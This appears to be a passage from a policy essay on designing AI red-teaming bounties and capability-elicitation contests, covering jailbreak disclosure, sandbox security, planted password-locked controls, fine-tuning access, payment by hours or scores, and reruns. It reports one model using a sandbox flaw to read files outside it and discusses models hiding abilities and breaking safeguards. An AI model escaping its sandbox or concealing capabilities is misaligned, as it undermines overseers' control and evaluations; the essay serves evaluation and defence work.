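Publishing jailbreaks in full would be dangerous, because attacks that beat one strong model often work on others. Publishing winning entries from a performance prize on a dangerous task could be worse. A developer can try to block a jailbreak once it knows about it, but a published scaffold that makes an open-weight model much better at hacking remains available to everyone. ARC Prize requires winners to release their code, which suits puzzles but would be a mistake for dangerous tasks. Instead, a second team could check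 the winning code in private, or the organiser could use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

An unguarded model also needs a secure sandbox, the sealed environment in which it is tested. Anthropic reports that one outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. Gray Swan spends staff time on reducing this risk. It has outsiders look for ways to escape from its simulated environments, and it monitors what the agents do. It also requires a person to steer each agent, and bars entrants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

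### Planted controls and wider access

Organisers would improve contests most by hiding some known abilities among the real targets, because only this measures recall, the share of hidden abilities that entrants find. If an organiser mixed 20 password-locked models with the real ones, under random names, and entrants recovered the hidden performance in 15, the estimated recall would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. If the same entrants found nothing in a real model, a starting probability of 0.5 that it hides a similar ability would fall to between 0.08 and 0.33. Random names also remove a bias in earlier planted contests, where everyone knew there was something to find.

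Organisers have tried planting backdoors and software flaws, but apparently haven't tried locking abilities in a contest for scores. Preparing the locked models could cost as much as the prizes. At $2 an hour, the 20,000 hours of processor time that Jane Street apparently used would cost $40,000. If a contest includes 20 locked models as controls and five real ones, four-fifths of entrants' effort may go to the controls. Locking 20 skills in a single model would be cheaper, but Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking one skill often unlocks others, so the organiser wouldn't have 20 independent tests.

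A bounty could include a model with weak safeguards as a cheaper control. If entrants broke it, that would show they were competent and trying, but not how many of the harder model's weaknesses they would find. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of the short tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, so its 5% on Fable 5 is more convincing evidence that Fable 5 is hard to break. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is also more credible because its testers did break two models.

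Wider access reduces a different error, mistaking what prompts can elicit for what the model can do. The easiest step is to give contestants what customers already have, including automation and the freedom to restart. For open models, the organiser can also allow retraining, as OpenAI did in its Kaggle contest. The main expense is then computing. Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about 250 gigabytes even at four bits each, so most entrants would need the organiser to supply the machines.

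The developer of a closed model could fine-tune it on training examples uploaded by vetted entrants, so that the weights never leave the company. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so the contest would have to be private. The organiser would also need planted controls or a helpful-only baseline to tell whether fine-tuning had recovered a hidden skill or taught a new one.

### Paying for scores, hours and failures

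A bounty that pays only for the first break doesn't capture results that fall short of one. Open Philanthropy prefers fine-grained grading to pass or fail in the tests it funds, and performance contests such as ARC Prize already rank entries by score. An organiser could also pay only for gains over its own best result. At $500 for each extra challenge solved, Palisade would have paid outsiders nothing in its first contest, where they only matched its score, and $7,500 in its second, where they solved 20 challenges and Palisade solved five. The organiser could publish a cryptographic commitment to its score beforehand, as Vulcora did with its trigger, to show that it hadn't changed the baseline.

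This design needs fresh, private tasks, or entrants may tune their systems to the questions. It also leaves entrants with more risk, since they can't see the score they have to beat. Paying them a small fee for each serious entry would offset some of that risk.

Paying by the hour removes most of that risk and deals with the possibility that nobody searched. It can also be much cheaper than a prize when people doubt that there is anything to find. The searcher in the earlier example costs $50 an hour and finds an ability, if it exists, at a rate of 0.01 per hour. About 294 hours of searching would therefore give a 95% chance of finding an existing ability.

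| To get up to 294 hours of searching | Searcher thinks 50% likely to exist | Searcher thinks 10% likely to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Prize needed | $100,000 | $860,000 |
| Average payout with that prize | $47,000 | $81,000 |
| Average wages at $50 an hour | $9,700 | $13,700 |

The prize has to be large enough to make the last hour worthwhile to someone who has almost given up hope, so it overpays for all the earlier hours. The disadvantage of wages is that the organiser pays them even if there is nothing to find, about $14,700 for the full 294 hours. But in that case the organiser still gets evidence that nothing is there, which an unclaimed prize can't provide unless somebody also recorded the search.

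The calculation assumes that hired people try as hard as people with a prize to win. Some won't, so an organiser would need to read a sample of the logs and still pay a bonus for real finds. Anthropic's private bounty proved so difficult that the company continued the work at an hourly rate, partly to keep participants engaged. The UK institute's bounty also offered hourly pay, but only for work that met its criteria.

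A contract could also require a short account of each failed approach and why the tester abandoned it. These accounts would help the next team avoid repeating the search and let the organiser count distinct ideas. Paying by the number of ideas would be unwise, because entrants could present every rewording as a new one. Hired testers are also likely to be less varied than an open crowd, so wages would work best alongside a public prize.

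### Repeating wins and reporting effort

Rerunning a winning entry guards against lucky results and mistaken judges. If a claimed jailbreak fails in all 20 reruns, its true success rate is probably below 14%. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a chat with 5,000 tokens in and 2,000 out costs 12 cents, so 20 reruns cost only $2.40. Long tasks cost far more to rerun. The better run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000, so three repeats would cost more than the Arena contest's whole $40,000 prize pool. An organiser of a contest with long tasks might rerun only the top few entries, on part of the test. Dziemian and colleagues reran selected attacks, but only after the contest, when the results could no longer affect the prizes.

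Publishing effort data is the easiest of these changes, since the organiser usually has the logs. It lets readers see whether an empty result came from a serious search, though it doesn't raise recall. Anthropic's June figures were better than most, but they left out the number of entrants and the share of work done by the busiest few, and the hours were an estimate. There is still no agreed unit for the human effort that goes into prompts and scaffolds, and Open Philanthropy has asked researchers for better ways to measure it.

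One option is for a performance contest to state its result for a given budget. FAR.AI already reports how much it costs to break safeguards, and Open Philanthropy wants evaluations to establish reliable upper limits on performance within a given budget. A contest could report, for example, that no entry scored above 60 after $50,000 of paid work, with fine-tuning allowed and 15 of 20 planted abilities recovered. An evaluator could then compare that budget with what a criminal group or a government might spend.
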